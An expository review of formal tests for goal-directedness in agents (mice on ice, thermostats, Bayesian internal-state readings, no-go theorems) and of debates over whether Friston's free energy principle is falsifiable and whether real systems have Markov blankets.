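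"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on ice. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenter either puts the cheese mostly on the left or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, a mouse that wants cheese should switch to choosing left, given enough trials to learn about the change. If it keeps choosing right, that counts against calling it an agent with that goal.

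Unlike MacDermott's score, this test can distinguish ends from means. The experimenter can make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because they would have built it differently had they known it would control a cooler. Similarly, a program whose training has finished generally isn't an agent by this definition, but the training process that produced it is. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. It also means we have to specify which system we are testing before we can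 say whether it is an agent.

Their method is guaranteed to find the right agents and goals only if several assumptions hold. The most demanding is that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes. Real mice don't, so a mouse that fails to adapt may want the cheese but be slow to learn. As with any auxiliary assumption, the experimenter can check this, in this case by giving the mouse more trials or a larger piece of cheese.

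MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, raise a different problem. The method requires the modeller to label some variables as mechanisms, such as the rule for how the ice affects movement, and others as ordinary events. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent in one version but not the other.

### Checking the internal states

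When a system's internal workings are known, and not just its behaviour, Biehl and Virgo look for a way to interpret each internal state as a belief about some hidden part of the world. For the interpretation to hold, the state that follows each input must represent exactly the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from the previous belief and that input. The system's output must also be the best action given its current belief and some stated reward.

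They illustrate this with a machine whose state is a single number between 0 and 1. We can read the number as the machine's confidence that a hidden switch is in position 1. Suppose it stands at 0, so the machine is certain that the switch is in position 2. According to the model in this reading, the machine's next action gives the switch a 1/2 chance of moving to position 1. A signal then arrives that has a probability of 1/5 if the switch is in position 1 and 3/5 if it is in position 2. By Bayes' rule, the new confidence should be

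(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 0.25,

and the machine's update rule does take it from 0 to 0.25. If it had gone to 0.3, this reading would be wrong. The machine also changes its action when the number reaches 0.1188, which is where the optimal policy for the example's rewards changes.

This is a strict test of a particular reading, but a much weaker test of whether any reading exists, because the hidden switch and the rewards are part of the interpretation and needn't exist in the machine's surroundings. The flat utility function is a problem here too. The test is also too strict for most real systems, since it excludes anything that only approximates Bayesian updating.

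### A theorem against purely behavioural tests

McGregor and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can't distinguish agents if we allow every combination of goals and beliefs. They assume the observer knows how the system would respond to any series of inputs. To ascribe a goal and beliefs to the system, the observer specifies an environment the system might believe it is in and an event that counts as success. The system fits the ascription if no other policy would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

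Every system fits some ascription of goals and beliefs. We can't identify real agents by requiring a unique fit, where the goal and beliefs allow no other behaviour. McGregor and colleagues show that the systems that meet this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment where any departure from it rules out success forever. A policy that randomizes can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well. The requirement would therefore count a clockwork toy as an agent but exclude a clever animal that sometimes picks at random.

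Watching the system learn wouldn't help either. If an ascription fits at one moment, an updated version of it fits at the next, by a rule close to Bayesian updating. (The rule has one quirk, which is that the system must always assume it hasn't succeeded yet.)

They call the result on unique fit "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and describe it as a challenge for tests like Orseau's. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) go further and question whether agents and non-agents can in principle be told apart in this way.

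The theorem rules out a test that works for all conceivable goals. But it doesn't show that Orseau's observer learns nothing, because the observer compares a short list of goals with a list of mechanisms, and the behaviour can count against either. The ascription in the proof amounts to the claim that the system believes it must act exactly as it does. This takes as long to state as the policy itself, so it has no advantage as a prediction. McGregor and colleagues accept that such an ascription would rarely be useful, and say that their framework lacks a way to tell which ascriptions are better.

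They suspect the answer lies in the limits of real agents. Such limits can change which behaviour makes sense, as in a well-known puzzle about a driver who must take the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses both exits. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gives him a 1/4 chance of success, so random behaviour from such a driver can be evidence of good planning.

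### Is any of these measures objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure can reveal goal-directedness as an objective property of a system. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

Some of their examples are variations on the mouse. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, we can't tell whether the mouse was seeking the hole. MacDermott's measure gives 0 in the first case, and in the second if the researcher considers only whether the mouse ends up in the hole. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues already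 say that a lack of evidence for goals doesn't show there are none, and putting cheese in the grid could provide that evidence.

A harder problem is how finely to describe the goal. A mouse that eats a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food, or it may want to stop another mouse from getting the cheese. Experiments can separate many of these goals. If the mouse is just as keen on bread, it probably doesn't want cheese in particular. But some finer distinction always remains untested, so a researcher can say at most that one stated goal predicts the mouse's behaviour better than the stated alternatives.

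Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each able to see what the other does. If one moves away from the cheese, it could be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. What each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, so the causal diagram contains loops, which MacDermott's method doesn't allow. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Kenton's method wrongly classifies a person and a robot with a shared goal as a single agent. These problems seriously limit the use of the measures in realistic settings, but they don't show that the measures lack objectivity where they do work.

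Another approach, taken by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), is to look for goals inside the system. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, Xu and Rivera train classifiers on the activations of networks trained with either sparse or dense rewards, and treat sparse rewards as a sign of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. A goal may also depend on facts outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow.

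To support the objection, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that such probes can fail even when the difference in training is clear, but it is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera for two reasons. Xu and Rivera's classifiers used activations, which are what a network computes when it receives an input, and two networks with very different weights can compute the same thing. The networks in the experiment also only learned to sort points into two groups, which is hardly pursuing a goal.

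### Relative but testable

The most general version of the objection is that the result depends on choices we make before measuring anything. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system has agency always depends on a *reference frame*, a set of arbitrary commitments made by the observer. One is where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and nearly every agent allows several plausible boundaries. Another is which causal variables to use, and in some cases we find an agent under one plausible choice but not under another.

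In formal proposals, whether a system counts as an agent can depend on how it is modelled. In Kenton and colleagues' analysis, a thermostat is an agent only if the boundary of the system includes its designers. They also analyse a common type of learning program in which one part, the critic, estimates how good each action would be and another part, the actor, uses these estimates to choose actions. They find two agents with different goals in a detailed model of the program and a single agent in a coarser one, and they consider both models accurate.

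But a measurement can depend on a frame and still be testable. The speed of a passenger on a train depends on whether we measure it from the carriage or the platform, yet anyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. Once researchers have stated the system's boundary, the variables, the candidate goals and the model of errors, they should agree on the system's score, which could be 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in practice if researchers state these assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

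The comparison with speed is imperfect. We can use physics to convert a speed from one frame to another, but no formula converts a mouse's score for cheese into its score for some other goal. We also have a reason to prefer some goals over others as frames, because they keep predicting correctly when circumstances change.

MacDermott's score lacks this check because it covers only situations in which someone has observed the system. Suppose the cheese has always been on the right and a mouse has always gone right. "It wants cheese" and "it wants to be on the right" both score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest recalculating the score after the kind of change that Kenton's method requires. Suppose the experimenter now puts the cheese on the left half the time, and the mouse sees where it is. If the mouse still always goes right, the score for cheese drops to 0 and the score for being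 on the right stays at 0.69. If the mouse follows the cheese, the scores are reversed.

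## What does the free energy principle assert, and could it be refuted?

Karl Friston's free energy principle is the claim that we can describe anything that persists as minimizing a quantity called variational free energy. Applying it doesn't require a researcher to name the goals a system might have, as testing for goal-directedness does. Whether the claim could be false depends on what variational free energy is and on how Friston argues from persistence to minimization.

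### Surprise and free energy

Suppose a bacterium is equally likely to be in rich water or poor water. It has a receptor that fires with probability 0.9 in rich water and 0.2 in poor water. These numbers define a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over observations (whether the receptor fires) and their hidden causes (the kind of water). The overall probability of firing is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a firing receptor has a surprise of −ln 0.55 = 0.60 nats.

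By Bayes' rule, the probability that the water is rich, given that the receptor fired, is 0.45/0.55 = 0.82. This is easy with two possible causes, but with a vast number of them nobody can add up all the ways an observation might have come about. Physicists, and later machine-learning researchers, found a way round the problem. Instead of calculating the exact beliefs p(s | o) about the cause s given the observation o, they choose approximate beliefs q(s) and score them with the variational free energy,

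F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)],

where the sum runs over the possible causes. The formula needs only the joint probability p(o, s), which the generative model supplies. Since p(o, s) = p(s | o) p(o), we can rewrite it as

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s | o)] − ln p(o).

The last term is the surprise. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the approximate beliefs from the exact ones, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Free energy is therefore surprise plus a penalty for inaccurate beliefs. The table shows what happens to free energy when the receptor fires.

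| Belief that the water is rich | Divergence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| 82% (exact) | 0 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A cell that starts undecided can lower its free energy from 0.86 to 0.60 by improving its beliefs. To lower it further, the cell has to change what it senses. If the receptor had stayed silent, the surprise would have been −ln 0.45 = 0.80, so under this model a cell that keeps its receptor firing will have less surprise on average.

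The formula can be used with different models. If we changed the probabilities to 0.1 in rich water and 0.8 in poor water, firing would be the more surprising observation, and a cell would minimize free energy by fleeing whatever makes the receptor fire. The claim that the cell minimizes free energy is therefore a redescription until somebody specifies the model.

### From persisting to believing

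Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, start with a system whose state x changes according to

dx/dt = f(x) + ω.

The flow f(x) describes how the system tends to move from each state, and ω is random fluctuation. The free energy principle assumes that the system has a steady state. If we released many copies of such a system and waited, the share of copies in each region of possible states would stop changing, although each copy would keep moving.

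Some mathematics follows from this. Write p(x) for the steady-state distribution and J(x) = −ln p(x) for the surprise of a state. Then

f = −Γ∇J + Q∇J − Λ,

where Γ measures the strength of the jostling. The first term pushes the system towards less surprising states, which counteracts the jostling. The second moves it around among equally surprising states, and Λ is a correction. On average, then, the flow climbs towards probable states.

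Even a bead on a spring in thick liquid does this, so the behaviour doesn't require striving. If the bead is a distance x from its resting point, the spring moves it with flow −kx. At steady state, its position follows a bell curve with variance Γ/k, so J is kx²/(2Γ) plus a constant, and −Γ times the slope of J gives back −kx. The bead moves towards its probable positions, which are probable only because the spring pulls it there. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, accept that the underlying idea is a truism: "on average, systems will do what it is that they do on average".

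The next component is the Markov blanket, a set of boundary states that separates the inside of the system from the outside. In a bacterium, the boundary might consist of the receptors, which the outside affects, and the flagellar motors, which the inside affects. Once we know the state of the boundary, knowing the state of the surrounding water doesn't help us infer the chemistry inside. Friston and colleagues derive this independence by assuming that the inside and outside don't directly influence each other and by restricting the circulating part of the flow. They also treat having such a boundary as what makes something a thing, so a system without one isn't a counterexample to the principle.

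The boundary links the averages on its two sides. Suppose that, measured relative to normal, receptor binding of b goes with an average concentration of 2b outside and an average level of 3b for a signalling chemical inside. An inside average of 6 then means that b = 2 and the outside average is 4. In general, the outside average is two-thirds of the inside average. Such a map from inside to outside averages exists only if each inside average goes with only one outside average. If the inside average were 3b² instead, a value of 12 could mean b = 2 or b = −2, so the outside average could be 4 above or 4 below normal.

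Finally, Friston and colleagues interpret the internal states as beliefs about the external ones. They "stipulatively define" these beliefs as the exact probabilities of the external states given the sensory ones. The divergence is then zero, so free energy equals surprise, and a flow that reduces surprise also reduces free energy.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The system follows a flow with random jostling and has a steady state | Condition on the system |
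| On average, the flow climbs towards probable states | Mathematics |
| A Markov blanket separates inside from outside | Condition on the system, and the definition of a "thing" |
| Average internal states map to average external states | Mathematics, given some further conditions |
| Internal states are beliefs about external states | Interpretation |
| The flow reduces the free energy of those beliefs | Mathematics, given the interpretation |

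No experiment could refute the mathematical steps. An experiment could show that a given system doesn't meet the conditions, but that would only mean the principle doesn't apply to that system. Researchers disagree about whether cells and brains meet the conditions. An experiment couldn't refute the interpretation either, because it amounts to a decision about what to call a belief.

*On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that needs no steady state and concerns whole paths through time. Its central claim is that, for a given history of sensory states, the most likely path of the internal and active states is the one with the least surprise. This is true by definition, because surprise is the negative logarithm of probability. This version applies to more systems but, as the paper acknowledges, does not specify the form of the flow.

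### Is the inference real?

When statisticians minimize free energy, the data fix the surprise, and all the improvement comes from reducing the divergence. Friston and colleagues point out that, oddly, the divergence in their argument above is always zero, so all the change comes from the surprise. The undecided cell in the receptor example, with a free energy of 0.86, could therefore never exist. Friston and colleagues ask whether calling such a process inference is "just teleological window-dressing".

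They answer by comparing the system with a Bayesian filter, an algorithm that uses a stream of noisy signals to track something hidden, such as an aircraft followed by radar. They argue that the most likely paths of a system with a Markov blanket are also the most likely paths of such a filter, and that this lets them go beyond saying that the system behaves "as if" it were inferring something.

The connection is mathematically interesting, but it doesn't make the claim easier to refute. A bad radar filter can lose the aircraft, but a system that meets the principle's conditions can't lose track of its surroundings in this way, because its beliefs are defined as whatever is probable outside given what it senses. Friston and colleagues also note that the argument still works if we swap the labels "internal" and "external", so that the water tracks the bacterium. Few people would conclude that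 the water has beliefs about the bacterium in any sense that helps explain what water does.

### The comparison with least action

Friston and colleagues say that the free energy principle is so simple it is "(almost) tautological", and they don't consider this a flaw. Biologists often ask what things must do in order to exist, whereas the principle starts from the assumption that things exist and describes what they must then do. Friston and colleagues compare it with the principle of least action in physics, which is also a general description rather than a falsifiable theory about how things behave.

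Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. For each path the ball could take, physicists calculate the action by subtracting the potential energy from the kinetic energy at each moment and adding up the differences over time. If gravity is 10 metres per second squared, a parabolic path that peaks at 4 or 6 metres has an action of −32 joule-seconds, and one that peaks at 5 metres has an action of −33.3. The ball takes the path with the least action, so it rises 5 metres.

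That prediction depends on the formula for potential energy. On the Moon, where gravitational acceleration is about 1.6 m/s², the same calculation gives a height of 0.8 metres. Without an energy formula, the principle of least action gives no height. According to Friston and colleagues, the generative model plays the same role in their theory as the energy formula does here, and a researcher who commits to a specific generative model has a specific, falsifiable theory.

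The comparison with physics is fair up to a point. Physicists can measure gravity by dropping a stone and then use the result to predict later throws. In the free energy argument, however, the generative model is the system's own steady-state distribution. A researcher who infers that distribution from where cells go can't then use it to explain why they go there. She needs an independent source for it, such as the cells' growth rates.

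In a footnote, Friston and colleagues suggest that Noether's theorem might be a better analogy, and credit the idea to Beren Millidge, who co-wrote *On Bayesian Mechanics*. According to this theorem, if the laws of physics have a continuous symmetry, some quantity stays constant. For example, the laws are the same in every direction, so a molecule floating undisturbed in space keeps the same angular momentum. The free energy principle has a similar form, in that if a system meets certain conditions, we can describe it in a certain way. Experiments can't refute a theorem of this kind, but we can use it to notice things about a system that we would otherwise have missed.

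If the molecule's angular momentum changes, we can measure the change and conclude that something has disturbed the molecule, but nobody can measure whether a cell's chemistry is a belief. The closest equivalent is to test the map between averages. A biologist could record the states of a cell's boundary, inside and outside many times. If the average state inside didn't map onto the average state outside, the cell would fail at least one of the conditions.

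Millidge also argues that we can compare unfalsifiable principles by the simplicity of the models they yield. A made-up "principle of prime action" could state that every object moves so that its action is a prime number. No motion could refute this, because we could always find an energy formula that makes it true. For the two-second throw, adding a constant of about 17.7 joules to the energy difference brings the action to exactly 2. But with the same constant, a three-second throw has an action of −59.5, so we would need another formula. The principle of least action covers both throws with one short formula, so we have a good reason to prefer it even though neither principle can be refuted.

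Researchers can test the free energy principle by comparing models of the same behaviour, one built with the principle and one without, and checking which is simpler for a given accuracy. This is a better test than asking whether the principle is falsifiable. The principle would do badly if its models were usually longer versions of ones that control theorists or biologists had already written down.

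### An empty structure

Mel Andrews goes further than Friston, arguing in *The math is not the territory* (2021) that the principle has no content at all and that this is not a flaw. The argument uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between a model's *structure*, which is its mathematics, and its *construal*, which is what a scientist takes the mathematics to be about.

A pair of equations from chemistry shows the difference. In 1910 Alfred Lotka used them to describe how the concentrations of reacting chemicals oscillate. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had multiplied and their prey had declined during the First World War, when fishing almost stopped. The two models had the same structure, but one construal was about chemicals and the other about fish. Data on fish could show that Volterra's model was wrong without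 affecting Lotka's, and refuting either model would not count against the equations.

Andrews traces a similar history for free energy. It began as a physical quantity, the energy a system has available to do work, and Richard Feynman used it in a method for approximating calculations too hard to do exactly. In the 1990s Geoffrey Hinton and other machine-learning researchers borrowed the method for statistics, where the "energy" no longer corresponded to anything physical. Friston then used the statistical version to describe how systems change over time. People who take the free energy of a brain to be a physical quantity are confusing the statistical version with the original one.

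On Andrews's account, the name "free energy principle" should refer only to the mathematical structure. Researchers have used it to build models of neurons, whole brains, developing embryos and societies, and philosophers have cited it in support of both materialism and dualism. A single theory that included all of this would contradict itself. Treating the principle as only mathematics avoids the contradiction, and Andrews is willing to "bite the bullet on vacuousness". Each model then needs its own experimental support.

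This seems right, and *On Bayesian Mechanics* largely agrees. It distinguishes the principle from the equations of motion that researchers derive with it, and both from empirical theories, which link terms in those equations to things we can observe. If so, "living things persist because they minimize free energy" is not a finding about living things. Andrews accepts this and criticizes papers that say the principle "explains" or "asserts" something about biology.

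### Judging it as a theory

Some critics do treat the principle as a theory. In 2018, the philosophers Colombo and Wright considered whether it might be just a modeller's tool. According to Andrews, they set that idea aside and assumed that the principle's probabilities are objective features of real systems, partly because Friston himself seemed to interpret them that way. Andrews thinks this assumption was unjustified. However, *On Bayesian Mechanics* acknowledges that early papers presented the principle as a theory of the cortex and as a unified theory of the brain. Colombo and Wright were therefore criticizing a claim that the principle's supporters had made, even if those supporters would now put it differently.

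Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, accepts that experiments can't falsify a principle and that the free energy principle is unobjectionable as mathematics. He then asks what it predicts about the brain when researchers use it as a theory, and which assumptions each prediction depends on.

If the brain can adopt any beliefs q, the exact Bayesian beliefs have the lowest free energy, as in the table for the receptor. Minimizing free energy is then the same as following Bayes' rule. As an account of perception, it makes the same predictions as the older hypothesis that the brain is Bayesian, and as any other method that reaches the exact answer.

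The predictions start to differ when researchers restrict the beliefs. One common restriction treats unknowns as independent. Gershman gives the example of guessing someone's height and weight. Taller people tend to be heavier, so exact beliefs would link the two, but beliefs under this restriction can't. This leads to systematic errors, and Gershman notes that experiments have found such errors in human behaviour. But this evidence supports the restriction, which researchers could have proposed without the free energy principle.

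Gershman finds the same with predictive coding, the best-known idea associated with the principle. In this account, higher brain areas send predictions to lower ones, which send back the errors in those predictions. To derive it from free energy, Friston and his colleagues assumed that the brain's model is hierarchical, that beliefs about different quantities are independent, that each belief follows a bell curve, that a certain approximation to the free energy is good enough, and that the brain improves its beliefs by moving step by step down the slope of the free energy. Gershman says the resulting predictions have considerable support. If they had failed, researchers could have given up any of these five assumptions and kept the principle.

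Gershman doesn't think the dependence on assumptions is necessarily bad, as long as researchers can check the assumptions in each application. His approach is compatible with Andrews's view that the mathematics has no content, because he shows where the content of one group of models comes from.

### Confusing the map with the territory

Other critics say that users of the principle confuse the map with the territory. A scientist can describe a cell in the language of inference, but that doesn't mean the cell itself performs inference, just as contour lines on a map don't mean that the country has them.

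*On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* replies to this charge by distinguishing two probability distributions. The scientist's model covers everything inside and outside the system. The system's beliefs, which its internal states determine, cover only what is outside it. On this account, the scientist has mapped a part of the world that itself acts like a map. She can keep the two maps apart, just as a historian can describe a sailor's chart without confusing it with her own description.

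This answers the charge that the mathematics itself confuses the two, but the reply depends on a very weak notion of belief. Ramstead and colleagues say that a system has beliefs in their sense if it estimates statistics of its surroundings, and that any system coupled to its surroundings does this. A stone that warms up in the sun would then have a belief about the weather. They add that they need to assume only that some quantity varies with the system's behaviour, not that the system literally performs inference. Critics who object to attributing real inference to cells can accept all of this.

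*The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston's commentary on a book by the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, gives "as if" a stronger meaning. Friston compares the brain to the moon. An astronomer can describe the moon's orbit exactly by treating the moon as a sphere, though someone planning a landing needs to know about the craters. Similarly, he says, brain activity can be described exactly as inference at a suitable scale. But the astronomer's claim is risky because she says in advance which predictions should hold when the moon is treated as a sphere, and observations of the orbit could contradict them. The claim about the brain would carry a similar risk if someone named the scale and the generative model before looking at the data.

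Ramstead and colleagues also argue that the free energy principle gives the best possible model of any system. They base this on its mathematical equivalence to the maximum entropy principle, a statistical rule for choosing the least committal probabilities that fit what we know. For example, if we know only that a die has six sides, we assign each side a probability of one-sixth. This is the best model given our knowledge, but it will be badly wrong if the die is loaded. Ramstead and colleagues accept that a model can be the best possible in this sense and still make false predictions. They write that the generative model does "most of the heavy lifting", that a wrong prediction usually means someone has applied the principle to poor information, and that trying to falsify the principle itself would be like trying to falsify calculus.

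### Can it tell us anything about brains?

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain works for its relevance to AI safety, calls the principle an "unfalsifiable tautology" and says he is therefore entitled never to think about it. Whatever follows from the principle also follows from its premises, which he sums up as something like having a body that holds together and keeps its internal conditions stable. Noether's theorem is also a tautology in this sense, but physicists who avoided it would keep having to prove it again. Byrnes has yet to find a claim about how the brain works that is easier to explain with the free energy principle than without it.

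He also argues that the principle is too general to tell us much about brains. It applies equally to bacteria, so it can't by itself imply anything about brains that isn't also true of bacteria. Questions about human creativity, or about what one brain area signals to another, have no close equivalent in a bacterium. He suggests testing any claim that the principle implies some behaviour by trying to think of a very simple system that keeps itself stable and intact without behaving that way. If we can think of one, the claim is false.

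Byrnes illustrates his complaint with a thermostat, which we can describe as switching the heater on when the room is cold, or as predicting a constant temperature and acting to make the prediction come true. He then asks what would happen if two thermostats controlled one heater. Suppose they are set to 18 and 20 degrees. The room will settle near 18 degrees if the heater runs only when both thermostats call for heat, and near 20 if either can turn it on. This is obvious from the first description, but Byrnes bets that people would find it very hard to work out from the second. He adds that calling both a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer "predictors" hides an important difference, since only the computer builds a forecast that it could use for planning.

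He exempts some related ideas from this criticism. The hypothesis that the cortex interprets sensory input by approximate Bayesian inference could be true or false, and he thinks something like it is true.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) defends the principle's generality, arguing that a broad framework gives people a common vocabulary for agents whose design they don't know in advance, which could include future AI systems. It also argues that control theory works well for engineered devices but may be a very incomplete guide to brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. Byrnes finds it natural to describe a lizard that moves between warm and cool spots as learning from rewards, and needlessly elaborate to describe it as predicting its own temperature. The reply argues that neither description is inherently more normal, and that scientists should find out which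 predicts the lizard's behavior better.

That last point is a good one, but it concerns two specific models of a lizard, and either could be wrong without refuting the free energy principle. Byrnes's argument from bacteria is also weaker than it looks, because a framework that applies to everything can still be useful for something in particular. Engineers need calculus to build bridges, even though it also applies to bacteria. Byrnes does show that anything specific about brains has to come from added assumptions, which Gershman also found.

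Ramstead and colleagues say the principle is so general that it is vacuously true of all sorts of things, including stones, and they regard this as an advantage. In their view, anyone who wants separate principles for living and non-living things is looking for something like the "vital force" that biologists gave up long ago. They conclude that the principle can't explain what distinguishes living things from non-living ones, or conscious things from the rest. This is a reasonable position for physicists, but it means the principle can't serve as a theory of what makes something an agent, because a stone meets its standard as well as a person does.

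Active inference might do better, since it is about agents that plan. But the reply to Byrnes questions whether it follows from the free energy principle, as supporters often claim. In the version of the principle that concerns paths, internal states encode beliefs about what is happening outside now. An agent that plans also needs beliefs or preferences about the future, and the reply argues that Friston's papers don't convincingly get from one to the other. It suggests treating active inference as a theory "merely inspired by" the principle. If that is right, tests of active inference's predictions could count for or against active inference, but not the free energy principle.

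## Do real systems meet the free energy principle's conditions?

No experiment could refute the free energy principle as a theorem, but Beren Millidge argues that it could still apply to nothing of interest. Its derivation covers only systems that move in a certain way under random disturbances, settle into a steady state and have a Markov blanket. Whether brains meet these conditions is an empirical question, and they might not. If they don't, Millidge thinks much of the research that applies the principle to brains would be invalid, although the theorem would still hold.

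Taken literally, the conditions exclude every living thing, because organisms age and die and so never reach a true steady state. The principle's conclusions might still hold when its conditions are slightly violated, just as astronomers can predict a planet's orbit well by falsely treating the planet as a single point of mass. But even a small violation might invalidate the conclusions. Much of the research on this question concerns the Markov blanket.

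### Gaps in the early argument

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examined Friston's 2013 argument. They found two definitions of a Markov blanket in the literature, neither of which implies the other. The first requires that the inside and the outside never influence each other directly, and the second that they are statistically independent once we know the state of the boundary.

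Suppose a bacterium's receptor fired a moment ago and is now silent. The chemistry inside may still be reacting to the signal, and the water that triggered it may still be nearby. Someone who knew the boundary's present state could therefore still learn something more about the water from the chemistry. In one of Biehl and colleagues' counterexamples, the outside, the sensors, the motors and the inside are each a single variable. The inside and outside don't directly influence each other, yet among moments when the sensors and motors are in the same state, the two have a correlation of about 0.15.

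Friston had also argued that the internal states encode beliefs equal to the exact Bayesian ones. He reasoned that the divergence between the two sets of beliefs must be at its minimum, zero, because it doesn't change as the internal states change. But a constant divergence need not be zero. Biehl and colleagues showed that it can be arbitrarily large, and that for some systems no suitable beliefs exist.

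Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied to an earlier version of the critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They accepted some of its points but denied that any defeats the principle, which they said applies only to systems that satisfy both definitions. Early papers had not made this restriction explicit, and Friston and colleagues called much of the critique "completely understandable in light of this omission".

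To make both definitions hold, Friston and his co-authors restricted the circulating part of the flow, which moves a system among equally probable states. Biehl and colleagues point out that a strict version of this restriction leaves the four parts interacting in a chain, from the outside to the sensors, then the motors, then the inside. A bacterium's receptors could then affect its internal chemistry only through its flagellar motors. Friston and his co-authors think such chains may be common where interactions are short-range, and they also describe a looser restriction that lets the sensors act on the inside directly.

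Later versions of the argument assign beliefs to the *most likely* internal state for a given boundary state, instead of the system's actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues call this a different proposal, which their counterexamples don't refute. But the most likely internal state depends only on the boundary state, so an observer could infer the same beliefs from the receptors and motors without looking inside the cell. That makes it unclear in what sense the inside encodes them.

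### Weakly coupled systems

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined some of the simplest systems the argument could cover, in which every influence is weak and proportional to its cause. If each of the four parts is a single variable, their equations imply that the correlation left between inside and outside, once we know the boundary, is roughly

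(ab + cd)/4,

where *a* and *b* are the strengths with which the sensors act on the outside and the inside, and *c* and *d* are the same for the motors. If all four strengths are 0.1, the remaining correlation is 0.005, which is hardly noticeable. But it is exactly zero only if the products vanish or happen to cancel, and stronger influences generally make matters worse.

The restriction on circulating flow is harder to meet. In these systems, it requires any two parts to influence each other equally. Each part of a bacterium's boundary would have to affect the surroundings exactly as strongly as the surroundings affect it, but living things depend on unequal exchanges of matter and energy. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the conditions hold only in a very narrow range of cases.

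They then asked how much we can learn from the principle about a system that meets its conditions. Suppose the outside and the boundary influence each other with strength 0.1, and the boundary is 1 unit above normal. The best estimate of the outside is then 0.1 above normal. As the boundary drifts back to normal, this estimate falls, at first by about 0.1 per unit of time. But averaged over all the times the boundary is at 1, the outside's rate of change is zero, because its tendency to return to normal cancels the push from the boundary. The free energy gradient matches this average rate, so it is zero even while the estimate is changing.

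Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population of organisms maximizes its fitness on average. Even if that is true, it is of little use for predicting what one organism will do next, because that depends on the organism's own history.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept the mathematics but deny that it undermines the principle. They trace the confusion to misleading notation in a core paper, which seemed to equate the average of the changes with the change in the average. They say the principle concerns only average flows and "says nothing about whether systems actually do really minimise free energy gradients". This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it gives up the claim that an individual system, such as a single cell, actually minimises free energy, which is the claim that would have interested a biologist.

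### Are blankets common in large systems?

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that a lack of direct influence doesn't guarantee a blanket, but they expect blankets in large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours. In their equations for the simplest case, an inside state and an outside state are independent given the boundary when a sum of products is zero. The sum has one product for each sensory state, which is nonzero only if that sensory state is linked to both the inside and the outside state.

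Suppose an inside state and an outside state each link to 3 sensory states, chosen at random. With 10 sensory states, the chance that they share none is 29%. With 1,000, it is 99%. This supports Heins and Da Costa's expectation for any one pair, but a blanket requires that no pair share a sensory state. If there are also 1,000 inside states and 1,000 outside states, they form a million pairs, and about 9,000 of those would share at least one. Links in a real cell aren't random, and the cell's geometry might prevent this sharing. Heins and Da Costa leave checking this in realistic models to future work.

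Ramstead and colleagues are more confident that real systems meet the conditions. They conclude from Aguilera's results that Markov blankets are rare in small systems, but say that "essentially all physical systems" have one.

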